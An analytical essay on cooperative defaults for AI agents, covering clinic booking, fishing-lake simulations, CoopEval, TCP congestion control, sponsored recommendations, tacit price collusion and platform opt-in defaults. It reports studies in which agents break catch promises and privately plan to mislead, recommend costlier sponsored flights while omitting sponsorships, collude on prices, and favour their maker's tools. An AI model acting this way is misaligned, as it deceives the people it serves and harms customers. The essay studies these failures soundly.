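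The model leaves out much else that a company would need to know. In it, two strangers meet once, at random, and the payoffs are only illustrative. It also doesn't include an estimate of how many real people are conditional cooperators. The clinic differs from the model because the other agents place their holds without seeing who has a cap. This means a capped agent can't persuade anyone else to hold back, so its user gives up 2 and gets nothing in return.

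### One greedy agent at a lake

The damage a single defector does to a shared resource depends on whether the resource can recover. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) simulated the worrying case, the four-to-one split at the fishing lake.

The simulated lake was like the one in Huang and colleagues' experiments, with a fish stock that doubled each month up to 100 tons. Five agents, each with the goal of maximising its own long-term income, chose their catches privately, then saw everyone's catch and discussed it. Five copies of an ordinary model, Qwen3-32B, kept the stock from collapsing for the full twelve months in all five runs.

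Kumar and colleagues then replaced one of the five with a copy they had trained further. They trained an "antisocial" version on invented articles and reports in which people mostly use AI to exploit others, and a "prosocial" version on matching texts in which people mostly use it to help others.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
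| Four ordinary agents and one prosocial agent | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Four ordinary agents and one antisocial agent | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |

In the first month, the antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average, while each of the others took 10. The others objected but had no way to punish it. In one run it took 30 tons, agreed under pressure to a limit of 10, took 12 in each of the next two months with an excuse each time, and then took half of the last 30 tons. Across all runs, when the agent promised to limit its catch, it exceeded that limit the next month 82% of the time.

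The agreed limit of 10 tons per agent in that run was already too high after the first month. Only 30 tons remained, which doubled to 60, and at that level five agents can take only 6 tons each without shrinking the stock further. A fixed default cap that suits a full resource can therefore become too high after one defection.

An honest user-first agent would probably do less damage than this one, which privately planned to mislead the others in every run. Ordinary agents also won't necessarily be robust elsewhere, however many are in the group, since groups of another model, OLMo, collapsed about half the time with no defector. Even groups made up entirely of prosocial agents lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, although formatting errors left over from training may have contributed to the failures.

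### Agents that cooperate only with cooperators

An agent can ship with a conditional default, under which it cooperates with anyone whose agent does the same and defects against everyone else. This is an alternative to always cooperating or leaving its user free to defect.

In Ao and Wu's game, suppose a fifth of people have such an agent and the agents can recognise one another. A user earns 3 when she meets another user and 1 otherwise, averaging 1.4, while everyone else earns 1.0. This reverses the original example, where the cooperative agent's users earned least. Selfish people would now want the agent too, because it earns more than their own and the advantage grows as more people adopt it.

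Protecting the user in this way means less cooperation at first, because the conditional agent refuses to cooperate with unrestricted agents even when their users would have cooperated in return. When a fifth of people adopt the conditional agent, average earnings across the population are 1.08, compared with 1.59 when the same number use an agent that always cooperates.

Conditional cooperation is harder in groups than in pairs. Suppose three clinic patients have the setting "one slot, as long as the others do the same", and a fourth takes an extra slot. If the three keep to one slot, they each end at −1 and the fourth ends at +2. If they retaliate by holding extra slots too, all four end at −1. Retaliating gains the three nothing, but it removes the fourth patient's reason to defect, because he ends at −1 instead of the 0 he would have had by keeping to one slot. The threat works if he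 knows about it. If his agent comes from a supplier that has never heard of the arrangement, nobody learns anything from the retaliation, and the group's total falls from −1 to −4.

The rule could tolerate a defector or two before responding, but then each patient would like to be the one it tolerates.

### Rules that keep selfish models cooperating

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for purely self-interested agents. They told six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. Every combination of models played together.

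The table gives the average result on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population whose users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | How it works | Mixed models | After users move to better earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | Partners change, and players see each other's past moves | 23% to 32% | – |
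| Repetition | The same players meet again with a probability of 80% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | Players may hand their decision to a program whose rules everyone knows | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% | 100% |

The mediator is essentially a conditional default that several people share. For example, it might cooperate for everyone if all the players delegate their decisions to it, but defect for those who delegated if anyone else does not. A player can't exploit the others by staying out, because the mediator would then defect for them. The models wrote and voted on these rules themselves, and one good proposal was often enough to get a whole group to cooperate.

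When agents compete, imitating high earners destroys cooperation in Ao and Wu's study but spreads it in this one. Ao and Wu's restricted agent makes defection more profitable by giving defectors somebody to exploit. Under the repetition, mediators and contracts in this study, defection earns less than cooperation once the others respond. A company worried about losing customers to greedier rivals should therefore care more about how its agent responds to defection than about how generous it is at the start.

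Generosity without such a response hurt the generous agent even where contracts were available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 56% in the contract games, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that occasionally defected.

Reputation worked poorly, which is a problem for agents that mostly deal with strangers. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Showing models more of a partner's history made the results slightly worse. A company that wants a conditional default should probably write the condition as an explicit rule, because a model that is only shown the other side's record may not reciprocate.

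Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all of these arrangements except the simpler form of reputation can support cooperation among fully rational players who look ahead. But everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium, because a conditional agent that expects defection will defect, and so will its counterpart. A default could avoid this outcome more easily than free choice could. If a large supplier ships the conditional setting to all its users at once, nobody has to go first, because their agents start out cooperating with one another.

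Because the models in these games were told to act selfishly, the results don't clearly favour cooperative defaults over user-first ones. A user-first agent would accept a good contract or mediator for its own user's sake. Two sellers' agents could also use contracts and mediators to keep prices high, and Tewolde and colleagues warn about such collusion.

### Why so few computers stopped slowing down

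Computers have shared the internet's capacity through a cooperative default since the late 1980s. When a link is full, it drops some of the small packets that carry data. TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, treats a dropped packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. Operating systems ship with this behaviour, and most people have never heard of it.

Floyd (2000) explains where the rule came from in *Congestion Control Principles*, a document from the body that sets internet standards. In the mid-1980s, parts of the network suffered congestion collapse, in which less useful data got through as traffic increased. This happened largely because computers kept resending data that had already arrived or was still on its way. Van Jacobson began developing the remedy in 1986.

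Floyd also simulates what one unresponsive sender can do. Three TCP connections share a link with a fourth sender that never slows down and whose receiver has a slow connection. The figures are percentages of the shared link's capacity.

| Sent by the unresponsive sender | Delivered for it | Delivered for the three others |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 |
| 52.6 | 8.4 | 38.1 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

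In this case, the unresponsive sender gains nothing by sending more, although it nearly shuts out the other senders. It would gain if the receiver were faster, and Floyd feared that software vendors would exploit this. If one vendor advertised a "faster TCP", its rivals would have to match it, and the network would end up with no effective restraint.

Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) asked in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* whether the network needed this restraint. They modelled senders that each adjust their behaviour to get as much data through as possible. The equilibria were reasonably efficient with an older version of TCP and simple routers, so the early internet could have coped with greedy users. They became very inefficient when the senders used newer versions of TCP.

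The later internet was therefore vulnerable to greedy users, but it did not collapse. In *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) think this is probably because the vast majority of connections kept using well-understood versions of TCP. Users most likely went along out of inertia. To defect, a person would have had to know that the rule existed and modify part of the operating system, just to get a somewhat faster download. Punishment probably mattered less. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* proposed that routers restrict connections that take a disproportionate share, but Floyd was still describing such penalties as proposals in 2000. Akella and colleagues found that a very simple router mechanism would be enough to make the equilibria efficient again.

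Software companies were less passive. Some early web browsers opened several connections to the same site, and each connection got its own share of the link. In response, the web standard recommended that browsers use no more than two connections per server. More recently, Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify moved to BBR, a method Google introduced in 2016, and most such companies said they switched for faster delivery. By late 2019, BBR probably carried more than 40% of the data that people download. BBR does respond to congestion, but its first version largely disregards dropped packets, and *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) reports that modelling confirmed earlier findings that it is unfair to older methods.

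Mishra and colleagues expect a stable mixture of BBR and CUBIC, the method it competes with, because BBR's advantage shrinks as more traffic uses it, until a website gains nothing by switching. Nothing similar limits extra holds at the clinic, because each one is worth 2 to its user however many others there are.

The history is much more encouraging about users than about suppliers. If delegated agents follow the same pattern, few people will switch off a cooperative default, and the pressure will come from a company that ships a less cooperative agent to everyone, much as some companies have already exempted user-triggered visits from robots.txt. Unlike a cap on clinic slots, TCP also gave senders some direct benefit from restraint, because slowing down can reduce their own delays and losses.

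### Taking the choice away

If each user is always tempted to opt out, and doing so hurts the group, a stronger remedy is to remove the opt-out. Gogoll and Müller argued for this in 2017 for self-driving cars, in response to earlier proposals to let passengers choose their car's ethics setting, the same idea as the ethical knob.

"Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting" argues that letting people choose their own car's ethics setting would probably create a prisoner's dilemma. Each passenger is safer in a car that puts its passengers first, whatever other people's cars do. But if everyone chooses that setting, the roads become more dangerous for everyone. People would therefore do better, by their own standards, under a mandatory setting that minimises total harm, even though it might sometimes sacrifice them.

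Survey answers show the same conflict. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, 76% of respondents in an earlier study said they would prefer cars to save the most lives. But when they rated how willing they were to buy each car on a scale up to 100, one that protected them and their families scored 50, and one that would sacrifice them scored 19.

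People can also refuse to buy the car. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that in the United Kingdom and Japan, a driverless car with any single mandatory setting attracted fewer buyers than one with no setting specified. If these cars prevent many accidents, a mandate that slows their spread could cause more deaths than it prevents, and personal settings might be better at first. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or mandatory.

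The objection about buyers is strong against a booking company that makes its cap compulsory, because patients can move to a rival whose agent holds two slots. It is weak against the clinic, whose rule would bind every supplier's agent and everyone who phones. A compulsory cap would also stop the shift worker from holding a second slot, even though it helps her more than it harms the others. With a default, she can ask her own agent for that slot instead of having to persuade the clinic to make an exception.

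## How a default presented as cooperative can serve the platform

Calling an agent "cooperative" doesn't specify whom it cooperates with or at whose disadvantage. An agent that holds only one clinic slot puts its user at a disadvantage to benefit other patients. A shopping agent that pays the first asking price does so to benefit the seller, yet the company behind it could truthfully call it pleasant to deal with.

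The usual definition doesn't close that gap. An action is cooperative if it is better for the group, so somebody has to decide who is in the group. At the clinic, the group was the four patients. If a company includes only itself and the businesses that pay it, an agent that sends customers to those businesses is cooperating. Banks pushed customers out of an overdraft default that reduced the banks' fee income. A platform that profits from its default has the opposite motive, and giving the default a friendly name helps keep users in it.

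### Agents that go easy on sellers

Suppose a user asks her agent to buy a coffee machine. One of the platform's partner shops offers one for $100, and a minute later another shop offers the same machine for $80. If the agent accepts the first offer, it saves everyone some haggling, but its user pays $20 more and may never notice. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* describes a similar case in which the agent's maker has a deal with the more expensive seller.

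The company behind the agent may gain very little. Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, pays the company behind a shopping agent 0.3% of the value of orders for promoted products (Manic, *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent*, 2026). That comes to 30 cents on the coffee machine. Over a million such orders, the company would earn $300,000 while its users overpaid by $20 million. Stores can add to the commission, which makes steering more tempting.

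An agent can be lenient with sellers without being told to. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and other agents ran the businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the business that offered everything she wanted, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The table gives figures from Microsoft's summary, also titled *Magentic Marketplace*.

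| Model | Took the first proposal | Took the second | Took the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Every figure is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each row may rest on as few as 15 purchases. Even so, the figures clearly show that a business in this market gains more from answering quickly than from offering a better price.

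The researchers attributed the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives, so the experiment isn't evidence that anyone tuned an agent to favour sellers. But a company that earns commissions has less reason to fix those mistakes. If it also controls which proposals arrive first, it can steer customers to its partners without mentioning them in the agent's instructions.

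Newer work is more favourable to the agents. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents search more extensively than human shoppers, and that a low position in the listings hurts a product less with agents than with people. Position still affected the final choice, mainly when the agents ran at low reasoning effort. Whoever configures the agent sets its reasoning effort, and higher effort usually costs more.

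An agent that looks only at partner shops can compare them honestly and still serve its user badly, because the biggest loss can come earlier, when it chooses where to search. In simulations for *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), shoppers bought a target product 4.2 to 4.8 times as often when their agent queried every platform as when it picked one platform first, although both methods showed them the same number of items. The product was on the list in about a fifth of single-platform searches and almost nine tenths of the wider ones. When it was on the list, shoppers bought it at much closer rates under the two methods.

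### A sponsor in the instructions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when a company does mention its partners. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time.

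| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

If a flight costs $600, the sponsored alternative costs $1,200, and the commission is 10%, one of the rates tested, a user who follows the recommendation pays an extra $600 and the company earns $120. The models' choices generally depended more on what the user could afford than on the size of the commission, so most of the models were probably acting on the company's hint rather than trying to maximise its revenue. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

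Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, but the models often left out sponsorships, and a rule against lying would catch very few of these omissions. When a user asked for an unsponsored airline and a model brought up a sponsored one anyway, the model failed to mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had recommended sponsors less than most models did, left it out in 98% of these cases.

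Telling a model whose side to take helped in many cases but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight at rates often above 90%, even when instructed to serve only the customer.

Asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, a more concrete request, worked better. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. When the user made this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. They did not test the GPT-5 models that had resisted instructions, so the request might not work on those. A platform could have its agent compare options before recommending one by default, which would most help users who would never think to ask.

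Comparing options can't protect a user who shouldn't buy any of them. In all 200 trials, the two OpenAI models promoted a sponsored payday lender to a user in financial distress.

The exact rates in these studies deserve some caution. Maier, Sopa and colleagues measured 45% for GPT-4o, while the original results implied about 71%. An early version of their set-up produced a sponsored rate of 4.7% because the model that graded the answers ran out of room to reply.

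### Sellers that stop undercutting each other

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside their group. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each shop $20, and each has an agent that sets its price in whole dollars once a day. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $22, each shop earns $100 a day and would gain nothing by cutting its price to $21. If both charge $30, each earns $500 a day, and customers pay $800 a day more in total.

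The shops are in a prisoner's dilemma. A shop that cuts its price to $29 wins every customer and earns $900 that day. If the other shop then charges $22 from the next day on, and the first has to match it, both go back to earning $100. Let δ (delta) be the weight an agent gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Staying at $30 is at least as good as cutting the price if

500 ≥ 900(1 − δ) + 100δ

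which holds when δ is at least 0.5. Two agents that care about tomorrow at least half as much as today can therefore keep the price high without exchanging a message. Economists call this tacit collusion.

For the two shops, keeping the price at $30 is cooperation, and concern for others can strengthen it. In the formula of Huang and colleagues, an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. Cutting the price raises the shop's own profit by $400 that day. If the group is just the two shops, its total falls from $1,000 to $900, so an agent with a λ above 4 keeps the price at $30 even if it considers only that day. If the group includes the customers, their $100 saving cancels the shops' loss, and the agent cuts the price whatever its λ. A company that trained its pricing agents to care about others would therefore have to choose carefully whose interests count.

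Researchers first produced this kind of collusion with simpler learning programs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that those programs often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them, whereas a language model works from ordinary written instructions. Researchers now also study how those instructions are worded. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) had two GPT-4o agents set prices against each other in runs of 300 rounds, under one prompt labelled collusive and another labelled competitive. A platform that writes the standing instructions for thousands of shops would be choosing between such prompts for all of them.

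An agent's stated intention to cooperate can be sincere even when the agent colludes. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers, and the most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate.

Collusion may be harder to keep up in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents, while real shops use different models, prompts and data. In the kettle example, cutting the price is worth 660 to an agent with a δ of 0.3, while staying at $30 is worth 500, so one impatient agent is enough to end the arrangement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines the same question in markets where the language models differ.

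Many shops may end up with similar agents because they buy them from the same supplier. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites an Anthropic blueprint for building both shopping agents and merchant agents with Claude.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, so we can't use it to estimate how much real customers overpay. But it does show a setting where the public is better off with selfish agents. Customers get the $22 kettle only if each shop's agent tries to take business from the other shop.

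### Sharing that feeds the company

Under some cooperative defaults, users share information. Suppose a platform's agents pool the prices that shops quote them, so that each agent can recognise a bad offer, and this saves every user $3 a month. The company then sells shops access to what the pool reveals about customers' budgets. The shops use it to charge each user $5 more a month, and pay the company $1 of that. Each user ends up $2 a month worse off, while the company and the shops gain $1 each. The pool would have helped users if the company had let only their agents read it.

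Some information can leak without a sale. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can infer how much a buyer would pay from how her agent acts on the description she gave it. For example, an agent that knows its user is a surgeon in a hurry might ask about next-day delivery before it asks about the price. The seller could then guess at the user's budget even though the agent hasn't disclosed it.

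Conversations also help sell advertising. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google reports using the user's query and the AI's answer to place ads in its AI search summaries, and Microsoft describes using signals from conversations to make ads more relevant. If a company asks users to share more so that its agent can serve them better, that reason may be true but leave out the company's interest in selling ads.

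A company can also limit cooperation to agents of its own brand. Suppose two of the four clinic patients use the same company's agent, and those agents offer unwanted slots to each other before returning them to the clinic. If one such slot is worth 1 to the other customer and 3 to a patient who uses another brand and needs the doctor more urgently, keeping it within the brand leaves the four patients 2 worse off in total. The company can fairly advertise this as customers helping each other, and the policy gives the excluded patient a reason to switch brands.

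Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* measures something similar in programming. In its tests, coding agents had to write programs that call an AI model, and so had to pick a company's software kit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, picked Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex, OpenAI's agent, almost always picked OpenAI's. The researchers then ran the same Claude model without the software that Anthropic wraps around it.

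| Claude Opus 4.6 | Inside Claude Code | Without the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Picked Anthropic's kit | More than 80% | 22% |
| Picked it after reading that OpenAI's was better | 88% | 16% |
| Named itself as judge of a contest although the prompt recommended a rival | 92% | 7% |

The wrapper contained a note on when to use Anthropic's kit, which seems to have led the model to prefer it. Free Systems found no direct instruction to favour the company, and neither agent rated code higher when it carried its own company's name. Developers may also like having tools from one supplier. Still, the user gets a recommendation that the model usually would not have made without the wrapper.

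### Who sets the defaults in AI shopping

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that shops and pays for its users. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse away from its store and complained that it had received no advance notice. Amazon told Retail Dive that agents that buy from other businesses should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about taking part (James, 2026, *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*). Amazon then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026).

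Amazon also runs an agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' websites. The business adviser Mark Neely wrote in *Agentic commerce defaults* (2026) that it includes those retailers by default and that they have to email Amazon to opt out. James also notes Amazon's use of the opt-out approach. Amazon expected Meta to respect its wishes from the start, but it leaves smaller shops to discover that they are included and then object.

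Amazon's security concerns may well be real, since an agent that can log in and spend money is an obvious target for fraud. But retailers like Amazon also have a commercial interest in keeping shoppers' attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to pitch extra purchases, as Goswami explains in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026). Amazon was still blocking outside agents in November, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

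In the same month, Google told merchants whose shop software supports its checkout system that their eligible products were now included by default, so shoppers could buy them without leaving Google. Merchants who want customers to buy on their own sites have to turn this off, as Schwartz reported in *Google Merchant Center Notifications For Native Checkout* (2026). Earlier in the year, merchants had needed to apply for the same checkout, according to Neely. By December, Google had extended the checkout from the United States to Australia and India, according to Schwartz's *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (2026).

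Shopify, which welcomed Muse, also enrols stores automatically. One default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day, as Manic reported in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (2026).

All of these defaults bind merchants. None determines whether a user's agent shares, holds back or bargains hard, so they are not cooperative defaults in the sense of the clinic's cap. They do affect users indirectly: when Amazon shuts Muse out, Muse's users can't compare Amazon's offers with others, and when Google includes a shop automatically, Google's users can buy from one more place. If Meta shipped Muse to avoid every shop that objects by default, the agent would be cooperating with the shops, but its users would have fewer shops to choose from.

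Some retailers give AI agents partial access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. If a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's agent takes over the basket.

### What pulls a platform back towards its users

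Companies have made public promises about these conflicts. The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's rulebook commits the company to optimising its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. These promises are useful because anyone who catches ChatGPT favouring an advertiser can hold the company to them.

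OpenAI's promise about system messages covers only its own products, but the sponsors in the flight tests appeared in a booking company's instructions. A travel firm that builds its agent on an OpenAI model has not made the same promise. OpenAI itself has more at stake than it once did, because it began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, as Maier, Sopa and colleagues note.

Losing users' trust can cost a company more than a commission brings in. If an agent costs $20 a month and the company earns 30 cents per steered order, it needs 800 such orders to replace the $240 a year it loses when one customer leaves. If extra payments from shops raise the commission on a $100 order to $5, it needs only 48. The calculation also assumes that customers notice the steering, but the models in the flight tests often didn't mention the sponsorship.

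*Monetizing Intelligence* argues that a better agent makes advertising more valuable, because the company knows better what the user wants, but that users also lose more when ads get in the way of the agent's help. If the company also sells a plan without ads, improving the free plan reduces what people will pay to avoid them.

Whether an AI agent can benefit both a platform and its shoppers may depend on what the platform sells. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a market with three products, two of which the platform offers. With one pair of products, an agent that buys for shoppers can't benefit both sides. Shoppers gain and the platform loses if the third product is a close substitute for the pair, and the reverse happens if it is very different. In between, both can lose. With another pair, both can gain because the agent gives shoppers access to more products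 and judges the premium product without distortion. If the AI only assists shoppers instead of buying for them, both sides can gain even with the first pair.

Everyone gains in some simpler cases. One is the cap when a single company supplies all four clinic agents. Another is when an agent spaces out its visits to a website, which gives the site one less reason to block it.

### Who gains, who pays, and what the company earns

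In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sally Hubbard asks whether agents serve their users or the corporations that deploy them. Asking this would reveal the problem with the partner shop that sells the $100 coffee machine, but not with the kettle shops, whose agents serve their own users faithfully at the customers' expense. To judge a particular default, a reader can ask who gains from it, who loses, and whether the company would keep the default if it earned nothing from it.

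| Default | Who gains | Who pays | Would it survive without the income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic slot at a time, free to lift | The other patients | The patient with the cap | Probably, as the cap brings in no fee |
| Partner shops first | The partners and the company | The user | Probably not |
| Unwanted slots go to the same brand first | The company's customers and the company | Patients with other agents | Doubtful, as returning them to the clinic is simpler |
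| Merchants included in an AI checkout unless they object | The platform, many shoppers and some merchants | Merchants who wanted the sale on their own site | Unclear |

Outsiders can partly answer the last question by experiment, even though they can't see a company's motives. Wu and colleagues changed which airlines were sponsors, and the recommendations shifted toward the new sponsors. Free Systems removed the company's wrapper, and most of the preference for the company's products disappeared. A consumer group could test a shopping agent the same way, by comparing its advice on shops that pay a commission with its advice on equally good shops that don't.

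A company's motive doesn't determine whether a default is good. The supplier of all four clinic agents might drop the cap if it stopped attracting customers, even though the patients would be worse off without it. A well-meaning company with no financial interest might keep the cap at a clinic where a spare slot is worth 4 to every patient, which would leave the group worse off.

Who benefits from a default can also change while the default stays the same. Suppose the booking company starts charging $5 to lift the cap. Other patients still gain from the cap when slots are scarce, but the company now earns more when the cap limits more users. It would have a reason to apply the cap even at clinics with plenty of free slots, where it protects nobody.

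## What disclosure and opt-out rules can fix

When a default may serve the company more than its users, the usual remedies are to disclose it and let users opt out. Both become harder when the default benefits people other than the user. A patient wants to know what her agent gives up on her behalf, the clinic wants to know whether the agent will keep to one slot, and outsiders want to know whether the company's agents behave as promised. Opting out may also suit one patient but leave the other three with fewer free slots.

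### Telling the user

A company might fear that disclosing a default would make it less effective. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested that idea with advance directives, which state what medical care people would want if they became too ill to decide. Some participants received a hypothetical directive with answers already filled in to favour comfort, while others received one that favoured prolonging life, even if that meant greater pain. Some participants learned about the defaults before they first completed the form, and the rest learned afterwards and could then revise their answers. The defaults influenced people's choices despite the disclosure.

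*Warning* (Hagmann, 2014), a set of slides from a talk by one of the researchers, adds that the notice told participants they could have received either version, so the pre-filled answers gave no hint about which was better. People often keep a default because they take it as advice, but here the default still had an effect even though the notice ruled out that interpretation. Some critics had instead predicted that people who knew about a nudge would resist it or even deliberately reject the default, as *Not Mere Trickery* (Rea, 2015) recounts.

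An advance directive concerns the person's own care, unlike a cap that protects strangers. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues tested a closer case in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), a default contribution towards cutting carbon emissions. The default raised contributions, and telling participants about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change that effect.

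Disclosure can still provoke people who disagree with the default. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) reports that people who learned of a default they disagreed with became more interested in recording their own choice about medical care. This was partly due to reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom. A poster is thin evidence, but the result is plausible, and a company should want it, because the patients most likely to act on a notice would be those who dislike the cap.

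These findings are good news for a company that wants to be open about the cap, but less so for its customers. If people mostly keep a default after learning about it, a notice can't do much to protect those who would be better off without the default. A shift worker may read that her agent holds one slot at a time, mean to change the setting but not get around to it, and lose a spare slot worth 5 to her the following week. The company was more honest with her because it gave notice, but she didn't necessarily make a more deliberate choice.

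### What Apple told iPhone owners

Apple ran into trouble with a default of this kind, Clean Energy Charging, even though it had described the feature in several places. The feature delays charging an iPhone until the local grid has lower-carbon electricity. The owner gives up a little control over when the battery fills, and everyone benefits from the lower emissions.

Apple's *Use Clean Energy Charging on your iPhone* said that the feature was available only in the United States and was on by default for anyone who set up a phone or updated it to iOS 16.1. The release-note entry, which 9to5Mac reproduced, described a "new setting" without mentioning that Apple had already switched it on. The wording in the phone's settings comes from a test version that iClarified's *iOS 16.1 Beta Adds 'Clean Energy Charging' Feature* (2022) described.

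| Where | What an owner could learn |
|---|---|
| Release notes | A new setting can try to reduce the owner's carbon footprint |
| Text beside the switch, in the test version | The phone will try to reduce that footprint, and learns the owner's routine so that it is full in time |
| Support page | The feature is on by default, and how to turn it off |
| Lock screen, when charging pauses | When the phone will be full, with a "Charge Now" option |

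According to AppleInsider (2023), the update came out on 24 October 2022, but few people seem to have noticed the feature until angry posts spread on Twitter on 26 February 2023. Some people mistakenly blamed it for months of slow charging. The feature works only during long charging sessions in familiar places, such as overnight at home, and only if the phone still has time to charge fully.

Others objected to the way Apple had introduced it. The Washington Examiner (2023) reported that Tim Latimer, who runs the energy company Fervo, supported shifting charging to cleaner hours but criticised the default and the limited awareness of the feature, and called for "better transparency and choice". Another user didn't want Apple to dictate how people used a $1,000 phone. Neither outlet estimated how many owners turned the feature off, so the complaints on Twitter may have come from a small share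 of them. Apple kept the default, and a later version of its support page still describes the feature as on when an owner sets up a phone.

Apple put its clearest statement on a support page, where people usually look after something has puzzled them. If Apple had shown a screen after the update with buttons to keep the feature or turn it off, owners would have learned that it was on before they heard about it from strangers, and this would probably have prevented some of the false claims about slow charging. The owners lost very little, so their reaction suggests that people can resent not being asked even when a default barely affects them.

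A booking agent could copy the lock-screen notice and tell the patient whenever the cap makes a difference: "There was a spare slot on Thursday. I left it free because you are set to one at a time. Do you want it?" A notice is most informative at this moment because the patient can see exactly what she is giving up. But it also encourages her to leave the default, because she gets a notice each time she loses out under the cap and hears nothing when she finds an appointment because other patients' agents held back. A company could correct this by also sending a monthly summary that estimates both her losses and her gains, but only if it knew enough about the other agents to make an honest estimate.

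### Telling the clinic and the other agents

The clinic faces a different problem because it can't see the patient's settings. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an emerging standard for communication between agents. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* explains that A2A requires an agent to provide an "Agent Card" describing its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. From the card, the clinic could learn which company supplies the agent and that the agent can book appointments, but the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave.

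The company could add a line to the agent's card such as "holds one slot at a time", but that line would describe the agent's default setting. It would be false if this patient had lifted the cap yesterday, and even if she hadn't, the model might not follow the setting reliably. A digital signature would prove who issued the card and that nobody had altered it. This would stop a greedy agent from using a considerate agent's card, but it wouldn't guarantee that an agent does what its own card says.

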